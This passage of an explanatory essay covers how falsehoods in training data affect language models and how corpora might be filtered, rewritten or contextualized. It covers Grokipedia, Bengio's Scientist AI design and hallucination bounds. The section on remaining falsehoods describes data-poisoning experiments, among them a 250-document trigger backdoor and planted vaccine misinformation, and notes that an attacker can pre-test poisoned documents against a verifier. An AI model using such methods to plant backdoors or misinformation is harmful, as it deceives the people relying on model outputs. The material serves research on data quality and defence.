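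Other work suggests that falsehoods do interfere with learning truths. *PretrainRL* (2026) describes models that assign a high probability to common falsehoods and a low one to truths that their corpus rarely states. The method adds reinforcement learning to pretraining to make the likely falsehoods less probable, which leaves more probability for the truths. It reduced factual errors on three benchmarks. This result supports targeting the falsehoods a model is likely to repeat more than it supports removing whatever a verifier rejects.

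The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that models trained on contradictory answers to the same question tend to prefer the correct one. But when the experimenters chose the false answers by a rule that the model could learn, the share of probability on the correct answer fell from 5 points above the neutral level to 7 points below it. The falsehoods that survive a filter are the ones its verifier tends to accept, so they are likely to have something in common. A corpus with 1.2% falsehood left over from filtering may therefore mislead a model more than one with 1.2% unrelated mistakes.

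### How much harm the remaining falsehoods do

A false share far smaller than 1.2% can do damage. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a widely used public corpus, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered corpus were more likely to make harmful medical errors than models trained on the original, but scored as well on standard medical benchmarks.

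Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, reports an experiment in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines. A language model had written the articles for five dollars. Harmful output rose by 4.8%. The researchers also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though the published scores imply that about one warning in five was a false alarm.

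The filter in the first example leaves 1,200 times as much false text as this attack planted. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because the filter's leftovers would be spread over every subject, while the planted articles were all about one. A corpus can be 99.999% accurate overall and still contain enough false text on vaccines to change what a model writes about them, so a developer would need to know the share of false text on each topic.

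For some attacks, even the share within a topic may be the wrong measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The attack with 250 documents worked as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of its corpus.

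This experiment taught models a response to a trigger, not a false belief. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the response survives the later stages of training, but further training on clean text weakened a similar one. Alber's team, by contrast, assumed that the number of false articles needed grows with the corpus. TechSpot quotes their estimate that a corpus of two trillion tokens would require 40,000. Both could be right. One possible explanation, which neither experiment tests, is that ordinary text doesn't show what should follow a meaningless trigger, so adding more of it doesn't weaken the response, whereas every accurate article about vaccines competes with the false ones.

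If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the size and purity of the rest of the corpus offer no protection. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get past a verifier with α = 10% has to plant about 2,500. An attacker who can test documents on the verifier beforehand needs to plant only 250 that pass.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied ordinary false claims instead, using Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had said that 183 people faced legal action, 24 of them charged with deliberately lighting fires. In the posts, this became more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained a model on text that included 100 such passages (1.76% of the total), then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15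 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

The 15 answers come from only three training runs, which produced 5, 2 and 8 of them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A variant is more troubling for anyone who plans to correct a corpus. The researchers put the right number, 24, into the posts but kept the misleading wording about arrests. A verifier that checks only figures would have approved these posts, but the model trained on them still asserted arson arrests.

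Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment shows that testing the trained model can also miss the damage. They taught eight models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cards. Asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time, but the false card came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. The direct question could also understate the damage. In a smaller test with half as many false statements, one model passed the direct question on 15 of 33 facts, but those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 cases in which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

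### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

A developer could also correct false text instead of deleting it. In June 2025, Elon Musk announced that the next version of Grok, his company xAI's language model, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. His reason, quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *'Far Too Much Garbage'*, was that any model trained on uncorrected data contains too much garbage.

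The premise that models learn falsehoods from their corpus is sound. Supporters also argued that leaving the corpus alone would not be neutral, because existing models lean towards the views of universities, the media and Silicon Valley. A model can also find mistakes in the kind of text it learned from when it has evidence other than what most texts say, such as a conflict between two Wikipedia pages or a step that a proof checker rejects.

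If Grok rates a claim true only because most of its training text repeats it, using Grok to check that text is circular and adds no evidence. Grok will accept a widespread falsehood almost every time and rewrite the few documents that deny it so that they agree with it. For that claim, α and β are both close to 100%, however well Grok does on average. Retraining makes this worse, because the rewritten corpus no longer contains the dissenting documents from which a later model could have learned the truth.

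Rewriting also makes false negatives more costly. A filter that wrongly rejects a true claim loses it, but a rewriter puts something false in its place. Take the simplest case, in which the rewriter replaces every claim it rejects with the opposite. With 1,000,000 claims, 90% true, and α = β = 10%, it turns 90,000 false claims into true ones and 90,000 true claims into false ones, and it misses 10,000 false claims. The new corpus contains 100,000 false claims, exactly as many as the old one. The false share after rewriting is

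pβ + (1 − p)α,

which equals the verifier's own error rate whenever α = β. Such a rewriter would improve half-true gossip, from 50% false to 10%, and ruin a reference work that was 99% accurate, from 1% false to 10%. A more careful rewriter could change only what it can disprove, which would lower β. But then it would leave most disputed claims as they were, and those were a large part of the motive for the plan.

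Critics were more worried about who would decide what counts as an error. Grok had named Musk as a significant spreader of misinformation, and many X users saw the plan as an attempt to make history fit his opinions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee had told Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI said the change was unauthorised and reversed it. Musk also asked X users to submit "divisive facts" for training, meaning politically incorrect but true statements. Even if every submission were true, facts chosen for being divisive would be a biased sample of the truth.

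### What xAI has done since

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, is the nearest thing to a rewritten corpus that xAI has published. It opened on October 27, 2025 with about 885,000 articles and grew to roughly six million. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared it with Wikipedia and found that much of its text was closely derived from Wikipedia's. The articles differed most on elected officials and controversial topics. Grokipedia also cited far more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, including dozens of links to sites like Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that academic and news sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's, and a repeat in September 2026 on 200 core topics gave the same result. These comparisons cover sources and wording and don't measure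 how many of Grokipedia's statements are false.

The editing process came close to the circular case. Readers could suggest corrections, but Grok decided whether to accept them, and by February 2026 Grok was also the main source of suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson, writing for Lawfare in August 2026, attributed 57.8% of all edit requests to Grok's own systems. They found that Grok had stopped deciding on suggestions around April 24, leaving 13,002 waiting.

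Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) reports that a mass rewrite on March 14 seems to have broken Grokipedia's edit log. Some corrections that Grok had accepted were now listed as rejected, although their content was still in the articles. Outsiders therefore could not use the log to estimate the verifier's error rates. At the end of September, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok had begun to recheck some articles and process suggestions again.

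There seems to be no public report that xAI has carried out the second half of the plan and retrained Grok on a rewritten corpus. Musk's announcements since then have mostly been about new data. *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (Free Press Journal) reports that in August 2026 he told employees of SpaceX, which now runs Grok, that the model would learn from internal company data, including their own work. A month later, *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) described talks about buying customer records from failed companies.

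## Recording who said what instead of ruling on what is true

A developer can make a corpus true without deciding which of its claims are true. "A broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck" is false, but "this website says that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck" is true if the website says it. Contextualization rewrites training text this way, turning an unproven claim X into a record that source S said X.

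Recording who said what keeps most of what a filter throws away, including superstitions, novels, and Marshall and Warren's papers on stomach ulcers. But a model trained on such records directly learns only what people say, so it needs some way to work out which claims are right.

### Tagging part of the corpus

In *Recursion in AI is scary. But let's talk solutions*, Oleg Trott proposed a simple version of the idea, labelling some internet text as true, some as false and the rest as unknown. The label would come before each paragraph or sentence in training. When the model writes an answer, the program would set the label to "true". Ordinary pretraining estimates P(text), whereas this version estimates P(text | label) and then samples from P(text | true).

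Readers objected that nobody could label enough text, since companies need so much that they train on poor data. Trott replied that the labels need to cover only enough text to teach the model the difference between right and wrong. This assumes that the model learns from data about as efficiently as a human, but language models have needed far more text than any person reads. Another objection was that single tokens have no truth value. Labelling whole paragraphs avoids this problem, but many paragraphs contain both true and false statements, so Trott allowed for a fourth label, "mixed".

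One commenter expected such labels to help a lot without fully solving the problem, and suggested a cheaper way to produce them. A developer would sort a corpus into clusters of similar documents, then have a language model read a sample from each cluster and describe the cluster, including how accurate it seems. The new model would be given each description during training but not trained to predict it.

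It is less clear what a model would learn from the labels. If people mostly mark encyclopedia articles as true and angry forum posts as false, tone predicts the label almost as well as truth does, and fixing the label at "true" might just produce calm prose. The labels also come from a fallible verifier, so "true" would at best mean "what the labellers accept". Still, a labelling mistake does less damage here than in a filter, because the text stays in the corpus and the unlabelled text around it can contradict the label. The scheme therefore depends on whether a model applies what it learns from labelled text to unlabelled claims.

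### Learning which sources to trust

There is some evidence that models can do this. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people, after replacing most of the names with random strings. The training text also contained definitions stating whose name each string replaced. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. The definitions always named the right person after the first tag and the wrong person after the second.

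In a second stage, the model saw only definitions of new strings and no questions. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the two tags differently. Yet it later answered questions about the new people better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions. The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

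Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the first stage changes how the model learns. After it, training on a reliable definition changes the model's parameters in a direction similar to the one that would improve answers about the same person. For unreliable definitions, the two directions are less similar. In the standard set-up, the researchers could not tell from the model's internal activity which tag had introduced a person. So the model seems to absorb less from the unreliable source during training, and probably doesn't look up the source when it answers.

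Two other results are less encouraging. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed that tag's wrong definitions more than the other tag's right ones, even though answers in the training data contradicted the wrong definitions. A source with a good record could therefore pass on its occasional errors effectively. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for a person's name, a third tag that was new to the model worked better than the reliable one, and they could not explain why. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one.

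These experiments all used artificial data with perfectly consistent tags. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) similarly found that putting a fixed string in front of useful training documents improved a model's answers about them. Real sources are harder to learn from because their reliability varies and text often doesn't name them.

Models trained on a lot of ordinary text do not seem to weigh sources well. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a particular news outlet had reported a figure and asked again. The figure was the right answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and the 132 outlets varied in reliability and popularity.

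How far the models moved barely depended on the outlet's reliability. It depended about twice as much on the outlet's popularity, but that effect was also small. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards figures closer to the truth, but no better at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones. Instructions such as "rate the outlet before answering" improved some results, so the models probably contain information about sources that they don't use by default.

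Ashkinaze and colleagues tested claims in a prompt, not in training data, and used only models from 2025 or earlier. A single score for each outlet also can't show that a source is reliable on one subject but not on another. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) discusses this limitation and cites work in which models did learn whom to trust from a history of interactions. So the skill seems learnable, but ordinary training doesn't reliably teach it.

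### Inferring truth from neighbouring statements

A model might also judge a claim by the statements around it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near false ones. A model that has just read that the moon landing was a hoax would then predict the next sentence better if it expected another falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat.

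They built an artificial corpus to see whether this is enough to make a model represent truth. Each example contained two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as a person and a nationality. With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that has memorised all the facts still has to hedge on the second attribute unless it can tell from the first which kind of example it is reading. When there are many possible attributes, being able to tell saves it

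H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the second attribute. That is one bit if half of the examples are true and about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

A small network learned to distinguish true from false examples even when 99% of them were true. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and at first it predicted the correct attribute in false examples too. After about 7,500 steps it abruptly began to represent true and false examples differently, and its predictions became less confident after a false statement. Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, is similarly sensitive to false statements. In statements about which language someone speaks, it gave the right answer a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

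This makes Trott's proposal more plausible, since a modest number of labels could attach to a distinction the model already makes. The artificial corpus had no differences of style, so the model can't have been relying on tone.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether the article presents each event as having happened. They found that two events from the same article were both "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But in an accurate report that nobody died, the death counts as a false event, so the figure doesn't show that mistakes or lies cluster.

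Also, "true" in the artificial corpus means the most frequent answer, so a model that learned truth this way would classify a popular falsehood as true. Frequency doesn't help when a falsehood is as common as the truth and follows a consistent rule. The models in the main experiments of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* did not learn to disfavour such falsehoods. A group of sources that are wrong in the same way could look just as coherent to a model as a group that is right.

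### The Scientist AI design

LawZero, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the most developed plan for training on attributed claims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

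The training data contains two kinds of record. Measurements, proven statements and the outputs of programs that someone has run are recorded as facts. Everything else is recorded as an act of communication, with its source, venue and date. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in its list of frequently asked questions in 2025. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true statement once the record includes who said it. When it is unclear how to classify a text, the contextualizer, the program that does the sorting, should treat it as communication.

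The truth of each claim is a hidden variable. A second model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for a record. Whenever someone has asserted X, these statements must include "X is true." The Predictor assigns probabilities to the hidden statements, and training improves those probabilities according to how well the statements help explain the records. In use, the system can sample several sets of hidden statements and average the resulting predictions.

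The training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability of each statement given a prior and all the records. The prior covers possible causal models of the world and could, for example, favour those with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues do not specify a particular training loss, and require only that the exact posterior be its unique minimum.

An ordinary language model continues a sentence about broken mirrors based on what people usually write. With the Predictor, a user can ask separately whether people say that broken mirrors bring bad luck and whether that is true. The Predictor also isn't rewarded for the effects of its answers, so training doesn't push it to tell people what they already believe. The paper's wider theorem states conditions under which training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm through many coordinated errors.

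"Honest" here means only that the Predictor reports something close to the posterior, which can itself be wrong if the data or the prior is misleading.

### One claim and two sources

A small example shows how the hidden variable works. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5, and a source asserts it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. After the source has asserted the claim, Bayes' rule gives

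P(true | asserted) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Further sources are easier to add using odds. The prior odds are 1 to 1, and an assertion multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. If a second source with the same habits independently makes the same assertion, the odds are multiplied by 3 again. A source that only repeats the first leaves the odds unchanged, because it would have repeated the claim whether the claim was true or not.

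| Evidence | Odds of true to false | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| One assertion | 3 : 1 | 0.75 |
| Two independent assertions | 9 : 1 | 0.90 |
| One assertion and a copy of it | 3 : 1 | 0.75 |
| One assertion, and one from a source that copies half the time | 4.4 : 1 | 0.81 |

In the last row, the second source asserts the claim with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if it is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it is false, so its assertion multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

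Mistaking copies for independent sources can make a Predictor far too confident. If ten outlets print the same press release, the odds should still be 3 to 1, the same as for one report. A Predictor that treated them as ten independent reports would put the odds at 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1.

The design could account for copying, because its causal models can include one report causing another, and the Predictor might infer this from each record's date and venue. This should work for a verbatim reprint, but it is much harder when a writer paraphrases a source without naming it, or when two articles rely on the same unnamed official. Bengio and colleagues write that contextualization keeps the Predictor from treating "unverified or socially repeated claims as ground-truth facts". That is right, but it leaves open how much each repetition should count, and they say little else about copying.

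The design's resistance to planted text depends on the same calculation. A false article is only evidence that someone wrote it, and the model weighs the possibility that its claim is true against other explanations for the article. But 250 planted articles that appear to come from 250 unconnected people could count heavily in the claim's favor. Bengio and colleagues claim only partial protection, and note that an attacker might also target the contextualizer.

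### Errors in sorting facts from claims

The contextualizer is itself a verifier, since it determines which statements enter as facts. Labeling a false claim as a fact is a far more serious error than labeling a real measurement as somebody's claim, because the posterior then gives the false claim a probability of 1, which no contrary testimony can lower. Sources that correctly denied the claim would also look less reliable than they are. When a measurement is mislabeled as a claim, the Predictor gives it too little weight, but other evidence can make up the difference.

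This is a good reason to treat doubtful text as communication. In the earlier corpus of 1,000,000 claims, 90% of them true, a filter with α = 10% left 10,000 falsehoods. If the contextualizer wrongly files 0.1% of the claims as facts, regardless of whether they are true, only about 100 falsehoods enter as facts. Unlike ordinary training, however, exact inference here would not let later text outweigh those falsehoods.

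Someone also still has to decide what counts as a fact. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a statement that enters as a fact, and suggests that designers could give some scientific statements the same status. Observations from medical studies and replicated measurements are meant to enter as facts too. Yet most readers know a measurement only from a published report, and a fabricated table looks like a real one. A stricter contextualizer would record only that a team reported the values, but then medicine would contribute very few facts.

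Proofs and program outputs are safer, provided the record is narrow enough. For a proof, it should contain the formal statement that the proof checker accepted rather than a prose version of it. For a program, it should contain what the program printed, without a claim that the output is correct.

Bengio and colleagues accept that the process may introduce rare errors. They would handle these with data quality checks and more abstention where safety matters. They specify what the contextualizer must achieve but do not supply a working one, so nobody can yet measure its α and β.

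The design has a better answer to the objection that contested questions may have no true answer. People disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false at all, but everyone can agree that a certain person said it. Recording the statement doesn't require deciding whether it is true, and the design doesn't guarantee that the Predictor will find the moral truth.

### Fields with few observed facts

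Outside mathematics and the experimental sciences, almost every record would be an act of communication. The Predictor would then train on very few observed facts in history or politics, and when asked whether X is true, it might instead predict whether people say X.

The reply is that the Explainer has to include "X is true" whenever someone asserts X, so the Predictor practises on such statements in every field. But the Predictor is never told which of these statements are true. It learns only whether a hidden truth helps to explain who said what, and there may be more than one good explanation. Suppose two schools of historians contradict each other on every question. The records fit equally well whether the first school is usually right or the second is. A few documents or excavations that settled some of the questions would show which school to trust on the rest. Without them, a Predictor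 with no prior preference should assign a probability of 0.5 to each side's claims.

Bengio and colleagues expect hidden facts to be the better explanation of what people say in most cases, because one fact can explain many statements. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that fact can account for similar statements by many authors in many languages. A model that treats each statement separately would need a much longer description. This is a good argument against treating every statement as unrelated, but a weaker one against explaining statements by a shared belief. "People have heard that broken mirrors bring bad luck" also explains many statements, and explains them better than the hypothesis that broken mirrors do bring bad luck. The Predictor would have to learn, from subjects where it can check claims, when a common belief is likely to reflect a fact.

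The paper lists this expectation as an assumption called factual latent dominance. It also assumes that, with enough data, the Predictor will give hidden statements their intended meaning. Paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements all limit what a statement can mean, which supports this second assumption but doesn't prove it. The paper describes both assumptions as empirical premises that would have to be tested in any real system.

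The closest existing experiments offer little support for the idea that short descriptions favour truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* describes two failed attempts to show that ordinary training favours correct answers because they are easier to compress. The models in these experiments had no hidden truth variables and no records marked as facts, so the results don't refute the design, but the assumption still needs its own evidence.

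### Computing the posterior, and starting from scratch

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over all the statements a language can express, so the accuracy argument concerns what happens as data and computation grow without limit. Its main result is that the Predictor becomes cautious, meaning that it rarely reports high confidence that the exact posterior does not support. For example, cases in which it reports more than 95% while the posterior is below 90% become vanishingly rare. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people ask. The argument also requires that the possible causal models include a correct one, that the data reveal enough about the world, and that nobody has selected the data to mislead.

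Bengio and colleagues recommend a safety margin when the budget is finite. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.05, a user who needs a posterior of at least 90% should require an answer of at least 95%. This works only if the user knows the size of the error, and Bengio and colleagues leave estimating it to future work. The margin also doesn't protect against errors in the posterior itself, such as those caused by undetected copying.

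The other large drawback is that the Predictor has to be trained from scratch. The design allows training only on contextualized data, and existing pretrained models have already learned from text that presents claims as plain statements. A developer would have to convert a whole corpus and then pay for a new pretraining run. The conversion would probably need a language model, so an ordinary model's judgement could still influence how the text is sorted.

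Bengio and colleagues argue that a well-trained Predictor would keep all of a language model's abilities, because one could in principle recover next-word predictions from its probabilities. They acknowledge they have not tested this.

The paper reports no experiments. Krasheninnikov's team showed that a model can learn to absorb more from a reliable source, and Ravfogel's team showed that a model can come to represent truth as a hidden variable, but both mostly used artificial data and ordinary training. Neither tested whether a model can estimate the probability of a disputed claim from a large body of attributed text. Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests, such as asking about the same claim as a fact and as something a person said to see whether the answers differ in the right way, and checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. They also say that fine-tuning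 an existing language model on contextualized data could provide evidence about the design, even though the finished Predictor would not be built that way. This would cost far less than training a Predictor from scratch.

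## Fine-tuning on checked facts

Even if a developer checks every statement in a fine-tuning set and all of them are true, the model can still produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Training on some true examples makes it hallucinate more.

### Why error-free text still leaves errors

Part of the explanation is statistical and begins in pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, relate the errors a model writes to its ability to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. A recognition test mixes equal parts of valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and errors, drawn at random from E. The model takes the test by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then

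error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training distribution.

The proof starts from the fact that twice the error rate on the test is the share of errors that the model accepts plus the share of valid statements that it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted can't exceed the probability that the model writes one of them. The share of valid statements rejected is, to within δ, the probability that the model writes something it would reject. Rejected valid statements each have a probability of 1/|E| or less, so together they contribute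 at most |V|/|E| to that probability. Errors contribute the rest.

Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would lower the training loss. So when the data contain no pattern that separates valid statements from errors, a pretrained model does badly on the test and must also write many errors.

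Facts that appear only once in the training data show how many. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved the original result for text written without a prompt, and the 2025 paper extends it to questions and to the answer "I don't know". Let s be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, m the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N the number of examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

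error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If s is 20% for birthdays and N is 100 million, the bound is about 18% minus δ. With a million examples it drops to about 8%, and with 10,000 it is below zero and therefore uninformative. For large N the bound is nearly tight, since some calibrated model has an error rate of about s.

A method due to Alan Turing uses the share of facts that appear only once in a corpus to estimate how much is missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear once, then about 20% of further birthday statements of the same kind would concern people whose birthdays the corpus never gives. A calibrated model writes about such people as often as real text does, and can only guess their birthdays. The resulting errors don't have to concern the facts that appear once, which the model can memorise.

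A filter for truth can make this worse by removing copies of a fact. For example, a dataset might contain 100 true birthday statements in which 20 people appear once, 10 appear twice and a few famous people account for the rest. If a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of the statements at random, 90 remain. About 20 of those are the only remaining statement of a person's birthday, so s, the share of statements that appear only once, rises from 20% to 22%.

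The result assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nobody could infer one from the others, and that each has a single wording. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to make errors in arithmetic or about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles. Models still invent article titles, so there must be other causes too. The original framework also has no independent notion of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a "fact" in it is anything the document distribution contains. If a verifier has approved the documents, a falsehood it let through counts as a fact, and a truth it removed from all of them counts as a hallucination.

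The bound still allows a model to avoid errors by abstaining. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and declines all others. Both satisfy the inequality because they have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. Later training can teach a model to decline, provided the scoring doesn't penalize declining.

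### True facts that the model doesn't know

Researchers had long suspected that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They took simple questions, such as where a town is, with true answers from the database Wikidata, and collected 170 answers to each from the model before fine-tuning. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

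The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point of best performance, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did no measurable harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it did worse on new questions. A straight line fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned).

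For a set that is half unknown, the formula gives 40.6% once the model has learned the known half and 36.4% once it has learned everything. The model also got worse on facts it already knew. After 50 passes through a set of only unknown facts, it correctly answered 56% of the questions that it had always got right before fine-tuning, compared with 96% with early stopping.

The model was more accurate after fine-tuning on facts it had sometimes got right (43.6%) than on facts it had always got right (40.5%). A developer who keeps only the facts the model always gets right therefore loses some accuracy.

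In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer open models. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. This drop did not occur when the training set contained only known facts.

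They attribute the fall to interference between similar names. They taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Learning a million places with assembled names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million with codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 new facts, they varied how closely the model's internal representations of the new places resembled those of real cities, and the drop in accuracy grew with the resemblance, from 2.1 to 10.3 points. The codes should have done as much damage as the names if new facts displaced old ones for lack of room.

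Kaplan and colleagues also take this result as evidence against the older suspicion that such training teaches a habit of guessing. That is less convincing, because they tested only questions that the model could answer before, and a habit of guessing would show up mainly on questions that it couldn't. The experiment explains why a model forgets, but it leaves open whether the same training also makes a model more likely to guess about things it never knew.

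Most of the harm is avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself. The model learned the new facts almost as well and lost about 2 points instead of 15. When they updated only the model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens, it forgot little and learned the question format, but it learned almost none of the new facts. Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, where the drop shrank from 7.4 points to 1.7 with the penalty and 0.9 with attention-only updates. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes a less demanding remedy, adding a small number of known facts late in training.

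### Keeping what the model already holds true

If training a model on truths it doesn't know does harm, a developer might select facts the model already believes. Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, compared this with selection based on documents. They fine-tuned three models with about seven billion parameters to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The training texts came from either Wikipedia ("gold" documents) or the model's own attempts.

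Newman and colleagues split each text into single claims and filtered these in one of two ways. The external filter kept a claim if the gold document supported it. The internal filter was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's internal activity while it processes the claim. A language model then joined the remaining claims into a new text, or wrote a refusal if none remained. They kept the number of claims per text equal across conditions, because shorter answers tend to contain a smaller share of errors.

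The table gives their results for biographies by Mistral-7B. "Supported" is the share of the fine-tuned model's claims that the gold documents support.

| Training text | Filter | Supported | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Gold documents | None needed | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Gold documents | Probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own | Random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
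| Model's own | Gold documents | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own | Probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The combination in the last row, which Newman and colleagues call epistemic training, gave the highest share of supported claims for every model and subject, even though its training data was less accurate than the data filtered with the gold documents. Its advantage over that filter ranged from 0.1 points (for plot summaries by Llama-2) to about 8 points. The probe also improved the gold texts, in which every claim was presumably true, so it must do something other than remove falsehoods. It helped most with rarely mentioned subjects, which fits the idea that it removes claims the model doesn't know.

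However, the developer still needs outside checking to train the probe. Newman and colleagues trained it on the external filter's verdicts about a separate group of people, books or medical terms. The probe can also fail completely, as it did for Llama-2 on biographies, where it rejected every claim in the gold documents.

The claims that only the probe accepted were also less detailed than those that only the documents supported, so equal numbers of claims didn't mean equal amounts of information. Part of the gain may come from teaching the model to be vague. All the fine-tuned models also write much less. Multiplying the columns suggests that the original Mistral made about 19 supported claims per biography, while the best fine-tuned version made about 8 in the biographies it agreed to write.

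Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested a model's recall directly instead of reading its internal activity. They split 3,468 answers, most written by volunteers, into claims. A second model wrote five questions about each claim, and the model to be trained, Qwen3-4B, answered each question twice. They kept a claim if at least two questions got an answer that implied it and no more than two got an answer that contradicted it. About 79% of the factual claims passed.

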